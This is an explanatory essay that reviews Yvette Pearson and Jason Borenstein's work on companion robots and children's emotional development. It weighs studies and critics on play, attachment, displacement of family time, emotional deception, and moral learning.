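# Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein on companion robots and children's emotional development

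## Who are Pearson and Borenstein, and what did they ask about children and robots?

Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein are philosophers at two American universities who began writing together about companion robots in 2010. A companion robot is one designed to interact socially with a person. They use the term broadly for robot caregivers, playmates, assistive devices and toys, so it can include both a furry mechanical seal and a machine that hands out medicine. They ask how these robots might affect the people who live with them. In several papers, they consider whether a child who plays with a robot, or whom a robot helps to look after, ends up better or worse off.

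When Pearson and Borenstein began their work, the question was mostly about the future. Researchers were testing robot caregivers in experiments with small groups, and public discussion in ageing countries such as Japan and Germany focused on the care of old people.

Pearson works in applied ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Her university profile, *Yvette Pearson*, lists articles on reproductive ethics and the marketing of genetic tests as well as on robots. Borenstein, at Georgia Tech, writes on engineering ethics and research ethics and has often worked with roboticists. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin asked whether designers may build robots that nudge users, steering their behaviour without forbidding any choice. In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) examined overtrust, the habit of relying on a robot more than its abilities justify.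 Pearson and Borenstein's first joint article was about conflicts of interest in partnerships between universities and industry, and some of their wariness about who runs the experiments carries over into their robot papers.

Pearson and Borenstein's series of papers on robots began in 2010 with an article on whether robot caregivers could expand freedom for both the people who receive care and those who give it. *Robot Caregivers* (Borenstein and Pearson, 2011), a chapter in the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics*, discussed care across the human lifespan. Children became the main subject in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability to Play* (Pearson and Borenstein, 2011), which appeared online in September 2011 and in print in 2013. *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children* (Borenstein and Pearson, 2013) appeared in the December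 issue of *Law, Innovation and Technology*, pages 172 to 189. Borenstein is its first author and lists it among the non-refereed articles in his curriculum vitae, Georgia Tech's *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D.* The pair's article on how robots for children should look appeared in print in 2014, and their chapter on moral development in 2021. Pearson alone wrote *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020), an essay for general readers in American Scientist. The account that follows draws their position from these other papers and the 2020 essay, not from the text of the December 2013 article.

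### The capabilities approach

Both the 2010 article and the play paper rest on the capabilities approach, an ethical framework for judging arrangements by what people are really able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it. Giving someone a computer, or teaching her to use a word processor, gives her a capability in this sense only if she can now choose among more things worth doing. Nussbaum's list of ten central human capabilities includes life, bodily health, control over one's environment, and play, which means being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation.

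Pearson and Borenstein prefer this framework to two older ones, utilitarianism and deontology, for reasons that especially concern disabled children. Utilitarianism has trouble with adaptive preferences, since people who have always had little may learn to want little. Nussbaum's example is women in developing countries who reported good health while showing physical signs of malnourishment. Deontology, the ethics of duties and rights, may put too much weight on the capacity for rational thought, which a child with a severe cognitive impairment may have only in part.

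Adaptive preference matters for play too. Nussbaum denies that children play by nature, since girls in some cultures get no opportunity to play and may not know how. Pearson and Borenstein extend this point to children with impairments, who may never acquire the capability to play if their surroundings offer no opportunities for it. Presumably such a child will not complain about the lack of play, so her apparent contentment is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

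Because of this starting point, they don't judge robots as good or bad in general. They treat a robot as a resource, like a wheelchair, and ask whether a particular child, with a particular robot and particular adults around her, can do and choose more than she could before. They imagine a child who can play with the robot, with the robot and other people, or with people only, and who benefits from having all three options. By the same measure, she would be worse off if the robot left her with no one else to play with. Pearson still applies this test in her American Scientist essay, where she asks designers and other adults to make sure that robots do not stifle children's development or limit their future opportunities.

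An adult is free not to use a capability she has, but Nussbaum thinks adults should require children to take part in activities that make them literate and healthy. Pearson and Borenstein accept that there is a special obligation to develop children's capabilities. Play suits this purpose because it lets children practise choosing fairly safely. A child can try something, see how it turns out, and try something else.

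Capabilities can conflict, and Pearson and Borenstein do not entirely resolve this difficulty. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom they discuss, worked from the same list of Nussbaum's central capabilities but was more worried. She concluded that people who hand caregiving over to machines may lose the experience through which they develop affiliation, practical reason and emotion, which are also on the list. Pearson and Borenstein offer no rule for weighing one person's play against another person's practice in caring. They rely on the robot remaining a supplement to human care, which should keep the conflict small. Whether families would use it only that way is an empirical question, and Pearson and Borenstein had little evidence on it.

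### The case for robots as helpers

Pearson and Borenstein wrote the play paper a year after Noel and Amanda Sharkey published a warning about robot nannies, and they took a more hopeful approach. They begin with children who have physical or cognitive impairments. A child who needs extensive care spends much of the day as a patient, and the adults around her can forget that she is also a child. They cite work by Li and colleagues on children with cancer, who often lack the opportunity to play, which can contribute to developmental delays and psychological problems. Some parents may not even see recreation as part of a good caregiver's job.

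In a study by Murphy and colleagues, nearly all the caregivers of disabled children reported harm to their mental and physical health. They often left their own illnesses untreated because they lacked time, respite hours or someone else to take over. After meeting the child's basic physical needs, such a caregiver may have no energy left for games. The child may also absorb some of the caregiver's stress.

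Pearson and Borenstein argue that a robot could help in two ways. It could take over some of the caregiver's work, leaving the caregiver less tired and with some free hours. Engineers were already building machines such as Care-O-bot 3 and CareBot to lift objects and give out medication. A robot could also give a child kinds of play that the child did not have. One programmed to share might teach something about reciprocity to a girl whose impairments keep her away from other children. Another might imitate some of what happens at a school or a park for a child who cannot get there. Adults watching might also learn what the child can do.

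The argument applies even to children who will not live to adulthood. Teaching them to manage money makes little sense, but play is worth having for its own sake. Pearson and Borenstein suggest that play may matter more for people whose impairments shut them out of work and politics, because they do not get the approval that society gives to productive people.

The claim that robots free up family time is the weaker half of this case. Murphy and colleagues did not claim to fully understand how a caregiver's poor health affects a disabled child, and Pearson and Borenstein say only that it is reasonable to assume a link. They cite no study in which a robot saved a family an hour a day, or in which the family spent that hour playing. A tired parent might use the time to sleep, which would be fine, or might gradually withdraw, which Pearson and Borenstein recognise as a danger. Some experiments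 do support the other claim, that robots open up new play.

### The experiments behind the case

The most instructive of them involved Lego. Prazak, Kronreif and colleagues (2004), a team at the Austrian company ARC Seibersdorf research, reported the first trials of a robot for children who cannot handle toys themselves. The robot picks a brick from a magazine, carries it over a board and presses it into place. The child chooses the brick and steers it with whatever movement she can make, using five keys, a head switch or a device she operates with her mouth. According to Poletz, Encarnação and colleagues (2010), in *Robot Skills and Cognitive Performance of Preschool Children*, the trials involved only three disabled children between nine and eleven years old and three non-disabled children between five and seven.

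Kronreif, Prazak and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Assisted Playing for Severe Physically Handicapped Children*, described three disabled children who used the same robot. A ten-year-old boy with severe intellectual impairment never understood that the keys controlled it. An eleven-year-old boy, who worked a single switch with his head, did not have much fun at first. The team then changed the switch's timing and how he selected bricks, and four weeks later he enjoyed himself much more. A nine-year-old girl who could move only her head played for more than an hour in each of her two sessions, building a wall. She said afterwards that she had enjoyed it because she could play without needing another person for the first time.

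Pearson and Borenstein note, from the 2004 paper, that children became too passive when the robot did too much for them. So if a ball lies just out of a child's reach, a robot that fetches it at once may not be helping her, since some frustration is part of normal development. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm. Its automatic mode was faster and took less effort, but the users thought more highly of the manual mode.

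The advice is sensible, but the Austrian trials provide little support for it. In the 2005 report, "passive players" are children who watch somebody else play for them or tell that person what to do, and they were passive before any robot arrived. Kronreif and colleagues left open how much automation was desirable, and they were considering more of it for children with multiple impairments, who might otherwise be unable to use the robot at all.

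Pearson and Borenstein cite the girl's remark as an example of how children might come to prefer robotic companions to human contact. That seems a misreading. Her robot was a device for placing bricks, and its builders insisted that it was only a means of using a toy, not the toy itself. She enjoyed doing without a helper. Under the capabilities approach this was a clear gain, and her remark is arguably the best single piece of evidence for their case. But we can infer very little from it about whether she would have wanted a robot for a friend.

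The project grew into a long-term trial with six of the machines, by then called PlayROB, at Austrian educational institutions, which Kronreif reported in *Robot Systems for Play in Education and Therapy of Disabled Children*. According to published results summarised by Poletz and colleagues, children in the later trials gradually mastered the robot, played on their own with concentration, and improved in spatial perception.

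The other main piece of evidence is a 2010 study by Poletz and her colleagues, most of them in Alberta. It tested eighteen typically developing children aged three to five, though Pearson and Borenstein's play paper is written as though it had tested children with impairments whom others thought "untestable". The children used switches to drive a small Lego truck in two twenty-minute sessions about a week apart. All of them could make the truck knock over a stack of blocks. Stopping it in the right place was harder, because a child has to grasp that letting go of the switch is also a command. The five-year-olds did this every time. To hit a stack off to one side, a child had to turn the truck and then drive it forward, and three of the five three-year-olds never succeeded. The team wanted a yardstick that would let therapists estimate a disabled child's level of understanding from how the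 child performed the same tasks, but it had not yet validated the tasks as tests of the relevant skills.

The "untestable" children were in an earlier study by the same group, which observed ten disabled children in free play with robots. Even those whom standard tests could not assess showed some of these skills. The remark that teachers had underestimated the children also comes from earlier work, in which children with severe cerebral palsy used a robotic arm to uncover a hidden toy. The central point still holds that a robot can let a child who cannot speak or use her hands show what she understands, and adults may revise their opinion of her. Pearson and Borenstein also infer that highly structured play may be neither necessary nor desirable, but the evidence hardly supports that, since uncovering the toy was itself a structured task with several steps.

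Their third example is the roboticist Maja Matarić's work with autistic children, for which they rely on a 2010 *Popular Science* article by Gregory Mone. They do not say how many children took part. The children were reportedly more inclined to interact with people when a robot was present, even with people who were not using it. One boy wanted to play tag with a robot named Bandit, but it did not play. "Now I know how my teachers feel," he said, which surprised observers who had not thought he was aware of his teachers' frustration. One remark reported in a magazine cannot establish that robots improve children's understanding of other people, and Pearson and Borenstein say only that the study "ostensibly" shows this.

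Pearson and Borenstein acknowledge that most studies took place in controlled settings and may not predict what happens over months or years. They add that roboticists conducted many of the studies and might be too enthusiastic about their own technology. Other studies from those years were also small. Borenstein and colleagues mention a 2009 pilot of a therapy robot with three children who had cerebral palsy, and a two-year study of the robot Keepon, published in 2006, with twenty-five infants and toddlers.

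By 2020, Pearson's examples of helpful robots went beyond disability. In her American Scientist essay, she describes a humanoid robot that Swiss and Portuguese researchers set up to write badly. Children are told that it must communicate in writing to complete a mission, so they correct its letters and practise their own. She calls the evidence of benefit preliminary.

The play paper had already proposed this widening, claiming that one can extrapolate from children with impairments to children without them. That step needs more argument than the paper gives it. The nine-year-old in Austria gained something that nothing else in her life had given her. For a child who can already pick up a brick, run to the park and quarrel with her brother, a companion robot would either add to these activities or replace some of them.

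## Can attachment to a robot harm a child or crowd out other people?

In 2010 Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, asked what would happen to babies and young children whose parents regularly left them in a robot's care. They worried about a machine that keeps a child safe and amused for so long that no adult needs to be there, though they did not object to robots as toys or teaching aids. They quoted online reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot, including one by a mother who said she had found her 18-month-old asleep around it at one in the morning. They could not authenticate the reviews and offered them only as an indication of what might come.

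Their argument draws on attachment theory, which holds that a young child's social and emotional development depends on the bond with a main caregiver. An attached infant takes comfort in the caregiver's company, becomes distressed when she leaves, and explores more freely when the bond is secure. Security depends largely on what psychologists call maternal sensitivity, although the term applies to fathers and other carers too. A sensitive carer notices a baby's signals, understands them and responds promptly and appropriately. A baby may learn to avoid a mother who plays with him when he is tired and feeds him when he wants company, and he may cling to one who responds unpredictably.

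The Sharkeys' main point is that a robot can respond to a child without understanding her. It might detect crying and say something cheerful, but a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one who has been abused, and telling them apart takes knowledge of the child's life. The Sharkeys also cite an experiment in which ten-month-olds crawled towards what looked like a sheer drop but was safely covered by a clear panel. The babies looked at their mothers' faces, went on if their mothers smiled, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid. A robot could smile too, but it would have to determine whether the baby should go on. The Sharkeys concluded that a child left with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder.

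That last step is the weakest, because nobody had studied exclusive care by robots, and the Sharkeys thought it would be unethical to do so. Research on human carers makes it plausible that a robot would harm a child if it replaced a parent, but provides much less evidence about a child who has both a sensitive parent and a robot. The Sharkeys accept this, and write that occasional use by a securely attached child may be no more harmful than a few hours of television.

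The journal *Interaction Studies* also published replies to the Sharkeys' article. Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse answered that it was too early to worry. The psychologist Gail Melson also replied. The Sharkeys had used her research on children and Sony's robot dog AIBO as evidence that children befriend robots. Belpaeme and Morse had a point about the machines of the time. PaPeRo, one of the more advanced childcare robots, told jokes or danced to get out of conversational difficulties. But if nobody may run the experiment, waiting for evidence means waiting for it to come from families who have already bought the robot.

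### What Turkle and Vallor feared

A robot might also hurt a child without replacing anyone. In 2001 Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, and three colleagues introduced sixty children to Kismet and Cog, two early sociable robots. Turkle described the encounters in a 2017 essay in the Valley News. The children, aged 8 to 13, asked whether the robots were happy and loved them. When a robot failed to respond, many took it personally. An eight-year-old boy decided that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. A twelve-year-old forced his pen into Kismet's mouth and told it to eat. Another eight-year-old boy thought a broken robot was sleeping with its eyes open, as his father did, and said it would make a good friend.

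A malfunction could hurt one child, anger another and leave a third untroubled. Turkle wonders whether "a broken robot can break a child", but brief encounters with robots are not enough to find out. She worries more that children will come to prefer companions that demand little of them. Some young children told her that robot dogs were better than real ones because they never get sick and leave no mess.

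Cynthia Breazeal, who built Kismet and worked on the study with Turkle, draws a different conclusion. She argues that people already have relationships with adults, children, animals and machines, and will work out where robots fit. Prescott and Robillard (2020) use pets to make a similar argument in *Are friends electric?*. A dog is not its owner's equal, yet people value its company for its own sake, so inequality alone does not make a bond with a robot worthless. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether a child with a robot will spend less time with people.

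Pearson and Borenstein report Shannon Vallor's concern that adults who hand over care to robots could get less practice at virtues such as empathy and reciprocity. A father who leaves every bedtime story to a robot, for example, gets less practice at noticing when his daughter is frightened or bored, which is a loss to him even if she comes to no harm. Vallor also allowed that robots might help some caregivers keep going, which is close to what Pearson and Borenstein hoped for.

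### Pearson and Borenstein's answer

Pearson and Borenstein never denied that a robot could come between a child and her family. In the play paper, they write that a robot's moral significance depends partly on how much of the child's care adults delegate to it. They worry more about a robot that works independently of the main caregiver than about one that assists her, because the independent robot may tempt adults to free themselves from their obligations. They presume that human caregivers will still be present for a significant portion of the time. By that standard, a robot could not be the only one to feed and hold an infant. The Sharkeys give another reason for this limit, which is that everyday care routines help form the bond between a child and her carer.

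Pearson writes in her American Scientist essay that nothing appears inherently bad about a child becoming fond of a robot, and that attachments to robots appear no worse than attachments to toys. She thinks a child's belief that the robot is a true friend may become a problem only in certain contexts, for example when the child spends too little time with parents and peers to balance it.

The two sides are therefore closer than the language about "robot nannies" suggests. Both can accept a robot alongside a loving parent, as long as it doesn't replace the parent. They disagree about how likely families are to drift into using it as a replacement.

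Pearson and Borenstein compare robots with things families already live with, which makes the risk of adults leaving children to robots look less alarming. An adult who wants to shirk her duties can use a television as easily as a robot, and Pearson adds that it is unclear whether robots isolate children more than television or video games do. She also complains that critics outraged at a child left alone with a robot often overlook parents who are obsessively distracted by their phones. A robot that appears to give a child its undivided attention might offset some of the damage. In their paper on play, Pearson and Borenstein imagine an intoxicated or distraught adult who would put the child in more danger by staying than by leaving. Leaving the child with a robot could then be the more responsible choice.

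These comparisons show that robots are not uniquely harmful, and that a robot may be the better of two bad options. But because they compare robots with things that are also bad for children, they don't show that robots are safe. For instance, the example of the drunk parent leaves out the option of a sober adult, which is what the child needs.

The Sharkeys had considered a more extreme version of the same argument. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, baby monkeys without mothers became attached to cloth-covered frames. They clung to the frames for reassurance and explored more bravely near them, but they still grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving abnormally towards other monkeys. The Sharkeys inferred that a robot might be better than nothing for a severely neglected child, but only as a last resort. They feared that institutions would use "better than nothing" as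 an excuse to buy robots when they needed more staff. Similarly, at home, a robot that helps a child cope with a distracted parent may make it easier for the parent to stay distracted.

### Which hour does the robot replace?

Suppose a five-year-old spends four hours at home each evening. She spends two with her father, one watching television, and one playing alone. Her parents buy a robot, and she spends an hour a day with it.

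Displacement means that a robot has taken a child's time or closeness away from people. To know whether it has happened, we have to know what the child would otherwise have been doing. Suppose a girl spends two hours a day with her father, then starts spending an hour a day with a robot. If the robot replaces television, she still has fourteen hours a week with her father. If it replaces an hour with him, she has seven, and over a year she loses 365 hours with him. The robot, the time she spends with it and, we can suppose, her affection for it are the same in both cases.

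Even if a robot replaces only television, the child may lose time with a parent. The Sharkeys point out that children get fidgety in front of a screen, so parents have to keep looking in. They argue that a commercially successful robot carer would have to allow longer absences. If a father used to look in six times during a daily hour of television, for two minutes each time, and no longer needs to, the child loses twelve minutes a day with him, or 73 hours a year. But a robot that did some of the housework could free that time for him to spend with the child.

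The classroom evidence is only partly reassuring. For *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?*, Smakman, Konijn and Vogt (2022) interviewed nine Dutch primary school teachers who had between them supervised 2,660 children working with robots. The teachers saw no lasting harm, and several said that shy children had gained confidence. But each child had between one and sixteen sessions in ten weeks, each lasting from fifteen minutes to an hour, so no child spent more than sixteen hours with the robot. None of the teachers systematically measured the robot's effects, and the researchers recruited partly through robot companies' newsletters, which probably reached enthusiasts. The article is also inconsistent about attachment, first reporting that five teachers had encountered "attachment issues" and later that no teacher had seen a child become too attached.

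*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, an eight-week randomised trial with forty autistic children aged five to nine in China. All the families already had a Qrobot, a talking, penguin-shaped desktop robot. Half kept it in use, and the other half put it out of the child's sight and reach.

The children who kept the robot became less anxious. Their average score on a guardian questionnaire fell from 37.8 to 32.6, while the other group's stayed at about 40. But social motivation improved among the children who had lost the robot, whose guardians' ratings rose from 32.8 to 41.2, and declined among those who still had it, from 35.1 to 30.2. Children without the robot also got better at judging emotions from pictures of eyes, going from 13.8 to 16.6 correct answers out of 28, while the others did not improve. One guardian said that her child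 could answer the robot's questions about emotions but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

Meng and colleagues had no usage logs or time diaries, so they could not say exactly what the children did with the time they had previously spent with the robot. Of the eighteen guardians in the withdrawal group who finished the trial, eleven mentioned more shared activities such as reading or outdoor play, and nine mentioned more tablet or television time. The robot may therefore have been displacing both time with parents and screen time. The guardians also knew which group they were in, which could have biased their ratings, though it is less likely to explain the children's results on the picture test.

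The trial was small, and eight weeks is too short to show a lasting effect on development. Still, the result is awkward for Pearson and Borenstein, who had cited a magazine report that autistic children were more inclined to interact with people when a robot was present. Both findings could be true, since a robot may help a child approach people during a supervised session but draw the child away from them at home. One boy in the trial retreated to a corner at home with the robot whenever guests came.

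### Bonds with AI toys and robots that stay

An AI toy holds open-ended conversations with a child using a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how children use such toys. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave three toys made by the company Curio to eight children aged six to eleven. The children treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out whether they were peers, authorities or companions. The conversations often broke down, and the children then tested and provoked the toys, much as the boy with the pen had done with Kismet. The study had only two sessions, each with 45 minutes for play and design work, so it can show how children first make sense of an AI toy but not whether they become attached to it.

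Children can quickly form some kind of bond with a robot. They often did so in a one-week home trial described in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026). Most parents were pleased, but one father wanted to know, before his family had a robot for a year, what breaking the relationship could do.

A week is too short to establish attachment by the standard in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026). A tie counts as an attachment or social bond only if the person seeks to stay near the robot, finds separation distressing and cares about the relationship, and if all this continues after the novelty wears off. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites a study in which some teenagers' playful use of companion chatbots developed into strong attachment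 and overuse, but cautions against applying this finding directly to younger children.

The longest study is Zhao and McEwen's *The robot that stayed* (2025). In 2021 they followed Toronto-area families who had bought Luka, a small robot that reads picture books aloud, for children aged three to six. Four years later they interviewed nineteen of the families. Eighteen still had the robot, though most families no longer used it much. Twelve families described an emotional bond with it. One nine-year-old said Luka was "kind of like my little brother", and added that he knew it was a robot but would be sad if it were gone.

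*What Are We Measuring?* (2026) classes these families' relationship with the robot as "dependence", a strong bond with little trust in the robot's abilities, and calls it potentially harmful. That is hard to reconcile with the interviews. The paper says all eighteen families saw the robot as a household member, but Zhao and McEwen found emotional bonds in twelve, and a robot that mostly sits on a shelf can't be taking much time from parents or friends. It seems more like a teddy bear that nobody wants to throw away. Four years is long enough to matter for development, but Zhao and McEwen asked families to look back, had no comparison group of children without robots, and did not measure the children's friendships, empathy or attachment to their parents.

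### Exploitation and loss

In her American Scientist essay, Pearson worries more about people and companies exploiting a child's attachment to a robot than about the attachment itself, which she argues is not usually the problem. As an example of harmless attachment, she describes a child who helped the "bad writer" robot with its letters and, after the study, wrote to ask how its mission was going. The child apparently cared about the robot and wanted to stay in touch. A company could use such concern to get private information from a child or persuade her to buy upgrades, so Pearson wants rules on data and marketing.

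She also saw that losing a robot could upset a child, such as a hospital patient whose robot malfunctions or has to stay behind when she goes home. The clearest case so far is Moxie, a robot that the company Embodied released in 2020 to support children's social and emotional learning. It cost $799 and used an AI model to chat with children about their lives. Four years later, Embodied ran into financial trouble and said that Moxie would soon go offline. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reported many online videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his grieving daughter that the company has run out of money and asks her to play with Moxie as much as she can.

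Videos like these can't show how many children grieved or for how long, since parents are more likely to post a tearful goodbye than an indifferent one. Research on the shutdown has mostly looked at adults. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed the company's messages and users' reactions online, and found that parents had to deal with the emotional and technical consequences largely by themselves. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) examines whom the public holds responsible for a child's suffering after such a loss.

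The children who gave up their Qrobots seem to have coped better. Meng and colleagues heard no reports of sustained distress, and one guardian said her child had asked a few times where the robot was and adapted after about a week. But these children had owned the robot for three months at most when the trial began. The researchers had also told guardians how to respond to disappointment, and the families could bring the robot back after eight weeks.

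Moxie's shutdown is a problem for Pearson's view that the danger comes mainly from exploitation. Embodied's failure hurt children because they had become attached to a robot the company could no longer keep running, and that harm required no manipulation. The comparison with ordinary toys also fails here, because a teddy bear does not stop working when its maker runs out of money.

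## Do robots that seem to have feelings deceive children or change how they learn right from wrong?

A child may cry when her robot shuts down because she thinks it will miss her. Emotional deception means leading a user to believe that a machine feels, cares or understands when it does not. Some philosophers think this deception is wrong even when it makes people happier.

Pearson and Borenstein were answering a version of this objection that concerned old people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argued that robots can only imitate love or concern, so someone who feels loved by a robot is usually mistaken. They say that caring for people sometimes means crying with them, and that a machine that cannot suffer or die does not understand why tears are appropriate. The Sparrows think we have a duty to see the world as it is, though failing in it is only a minor fault.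 Their main point is that people want to be loved, and believing they are loved does not give them what they want. They compare the robot to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life, for which most of us would not trade a real one. On this view, giving an old woman the illusion of love harms her even if she enjoys it.

The duty to see the world as it is hardly applies to a four-year-old who thinks her teddy bear is cold. But the objection's main point does apply to children, because a child wants her father to love her, not just to seem to. The Sparrows allow that someone might enjoy a robot without being deluded about it, as one might enjoy an interesting view from a window. The objection therefore depends on what children believe about their robots.

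Sharkey and Sharkey raised the same objection to robot nannies. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (Constantinescu and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Sharkeys' later view that deception arises whenever a robot's appearance and programmed behaviour create the illusion that it is sentient, caring or loving. Parents can believe the illusion too, and decide that the robot is meeting their child's emotional needs.

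### Pearson and Borenstein's replies

Pearson and Borenstein point out that people often accept deception from actors, from novelists, and from acquaintances who say they are fine when we ask in passing. In her American Scientist essay, Pearson adds the example of parents who keep up the myth of Santa Claus or call a child's scribble an impressive work of art.

An audience knows that an actor is acting, but a four-year-old may not know that a robot's affection is an act. Santa Claus is a better comparison, since small children believe in him. But parents usually tell that story for the child's enjoyment and expect her to outgrow it, while a company that sells a robot friend may profit if she goes on believing. Overpraising a child's scribble is a weaker comparison, because a father who does this misleads his daughter about her drawing but does love her, while a robot's affection is itself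 false.

Pearson and Borenstein also ask whether the robot deceives the user, other people mislead her about what it is, or she deceives herself. A lonely adult might deceive herself by choosing not to think about what she knows she has bought, but a small child can't do this because she never knew what the robot was. Pearson and Borenstein note that roboticists use large eyes and other features to evoke strong emotional responses from children. If a company does this to sell a robot, the company is responsible for much of what the child then believes.

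Even Pearson's example of harmless attachment, the robot with bad handwriting, involved deception, because adults made up the robot's mission. Pashevich (2021), in *Can communication with social robots influence how children develop empathy?*, criticises a similar handwriting experiment, pointing out that a robot cannot forget how to write its name unless someone programs it to. The adults were clearly responsible for the deception, though it probably did these children no harm and may have helped them practise.

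In another reply, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh warns against assuming that we have direct access to other people's minds. Pearson and Borenstein infer that a child doesn't necessarily judge another person's feelings more accurately than a robot's. That may be true of particular feelings, since a girl can think her mother is angry when her mother is only tired. But the girl is right that her mother has feelings, and she can learn more by asking or by watching what her mother does next. If she wonders whether her robot is sad, paying closer attention won't help, because as far as anyone knows the robot feels no sadness.

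The most promising reply to the charge of deception is that children may be playing. The historian Johan Huizinga described play as creating an altered reality and staying in it for a while. Pearson and Borenstein therefore suggest that robots might give children more room for imagination without damaging their grasp of the truth. A girl who pours tea for her toy bear has not been deceived, and if children treat robots the same way, most of the objection no longer applies.

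### Are children pretending?

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues compared how eighty children played with the robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog of about the same size. They presented the study in 2004 and in 2006 published the longer version that Pearson and Borenstein cite. Half the children were about three to four years old, and half were about five to six. Each child spent about 45 minutes playing with both dogs and answering questions about them.

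The children answered as we would expect if they were pretending with both AIBO and the stuffed dog. On average, 66% of answers credited AIBO with mental states such as feeling happy, compared with 64% for the stuffed dog. Only about a quarter of answers treated AIBO as alive, and a fifth did so for the stuffed dog.

But the children behaved quite differently with the two dogs. They made the stuffed dog move, bark or chase a toy 207 times, but did this with AIBO only 20 times. They more often tried to get a response from AIBO, for instance by putting a ball in front of it and telling it to kick. The researchers counted 683 such attempts at reciprocity with AIBO and 180 with the stuffed dog. They suggested that children may see the robot as a new kind of thing, alive in some respects and not in others. Asking whether it is alive would then be like asking whether an orange object is red or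 yellow.

This weakens the comparison with pretend play. A child decides what her bear says and feels, but a robot acts whether or not she has imagined anything. Pashevich cites Turkle's similar point that children partly lose control of play with such toys. Pashevich also describes a 2010 review by Severson and Carlson, which concluded that children really attribute mental states to robots rather than only pretending to. Children as old as eleven could accept that a robot was not biologically alive and still credit it with feelings, intelligence and moral standing.

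Telling children the truth may therefore change less than adults hope. Constantinescu and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Bartlett and colleagues in which explaining that robots are "mere mechanisms" did not seem to have much effect on the mental states children attributed to them. Children can also stay attached to something they know is a robot, as the nine-year-old did with his "little brother" Luka. Still, the 2004 study is a poor guide to AI toys, which can answer when a child asks whether they love her. If the toy says in a warm voice that it has no feelings, the warmth may well convince her that it does.

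Children are not completely fooled, though. Constantinescu and colleagues also cite research by Breazeal and others that found children attributed mental states to robots but were not very eager to grant them liberties or rights.

### Which deceptions do they rule out?

Pearson and Borenstein write that designers and users should avoid "morally problematic deception or manipulation" of children, but this leaves open which deceptions are problematic. Pearson later answered only part of this question, saying that human company can balance a false belief in the robot's friendship.

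Human company protects a child from having only a robot for a friend, but a girl with loving parents and plenty of friends can still believe that her robot will be sad unless she buys it an upgrade. Pearson's warning about companies that exploit attachment covers this case, so her view needs that warning as well as the condition that children have human company.

The play paper also contains a stricter idea, that it may be wrong to let a child bond so closely with a robot that she depends on it before she can understand its nature and limitations. If Severson and Carlson are right about eleven-year-olds, this could rule out close bonds with robots for most of primary school. Presumably Pearson and Borenstein didn't intend that, but they don't say how much understanding is enough.

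Removing the deception could also remove some of the benefit. Pashevich describes work by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues on robots for cognitive rehabilitation. A child bonds more strongly with a robot that adapts to her emotions. The bond helps the therapy, but she may come to depend emotionally on feelings that the robot only displays. A therapist might reasonably accept that risk for a few supervised sessions, but it is harder to justify in a toy that stays in a child's bedroom for years.

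### What should a robot do when a child kicks it?

Pearson and Borenstein value the capability to play partly because children learn moral rules through play. A boy who lets another child have a toy and gets it back later learns something about fairness, reciprocity and patience. Pearson and Borenstein draw on *Wild Justice*, a book about morality in animals in which Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce argue that social play teaches individuals what others will accept. Play can also make animals more flexible in their behaviour and better at learning. Pearson and Borenstein propose judging a play robot partly by whether it achieves similar results, and say that whether robots can help is largely an open question.

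Kahn and colleagues doubted that children could fully learn right from wrong from a robot. They compared caring about the robot dog AIBO with crying when an old car goes to the junkyard. An adult can care about a car by projecting life and personality onto it, but a child may first have to learn about life and personality from beings that really feel. A robot also doesn't want the toy it shares, so a child can learn from it how to take turns, but less easily why her brother minds waiting.

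Suppose a child repeatedly kicks her robot. Pearson and Borenstein ask whether the robot should ignore her, reprimand her or refuse to play. They think a robot designed to help socialise children should show her that breaking social rules has consequences, as a dog does by growling or biting. The robot must not hurt her, but it could refuse to play for a set time. They also want an adult nearby, because without one it is hard to say who should decide what happens next.

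Pearson and Borenstein have some hope that children will treat robots well anyway. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, children hit, squashed, threw or otherwise mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. Pearson and Borenstein suggest as a working hypothesis that the children thought the robot deserved some respect, but add that the children may just have been more afraid of it.

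Fear looks like the better explanation. Children startled, acted warily or moved away 143 times with AIBO and once with the stuffed dog. Their answers about how people should treat the two dogs were also similar, with 63% giving AIBO moral standing and 67% giving it to the stuffed dog. Children also often throw soft toys around without meaning harm. In a 2009 study by Melson and colleagues, summarised in The Psychologist, children were no more likely to say it was okay to hit a robot dog than a real one. Their interview answers do not show how they would act when no adult was watching.

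Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues observed a robot in a Japanese shopping mall over 13 days and interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused it. Children in the mall blocked the robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Most of those interviewed thought the robot was human-like, and most abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Pashevich reports that half of them believed it could feel pain and stress but kept abusing it, and that four said they had copied other children.

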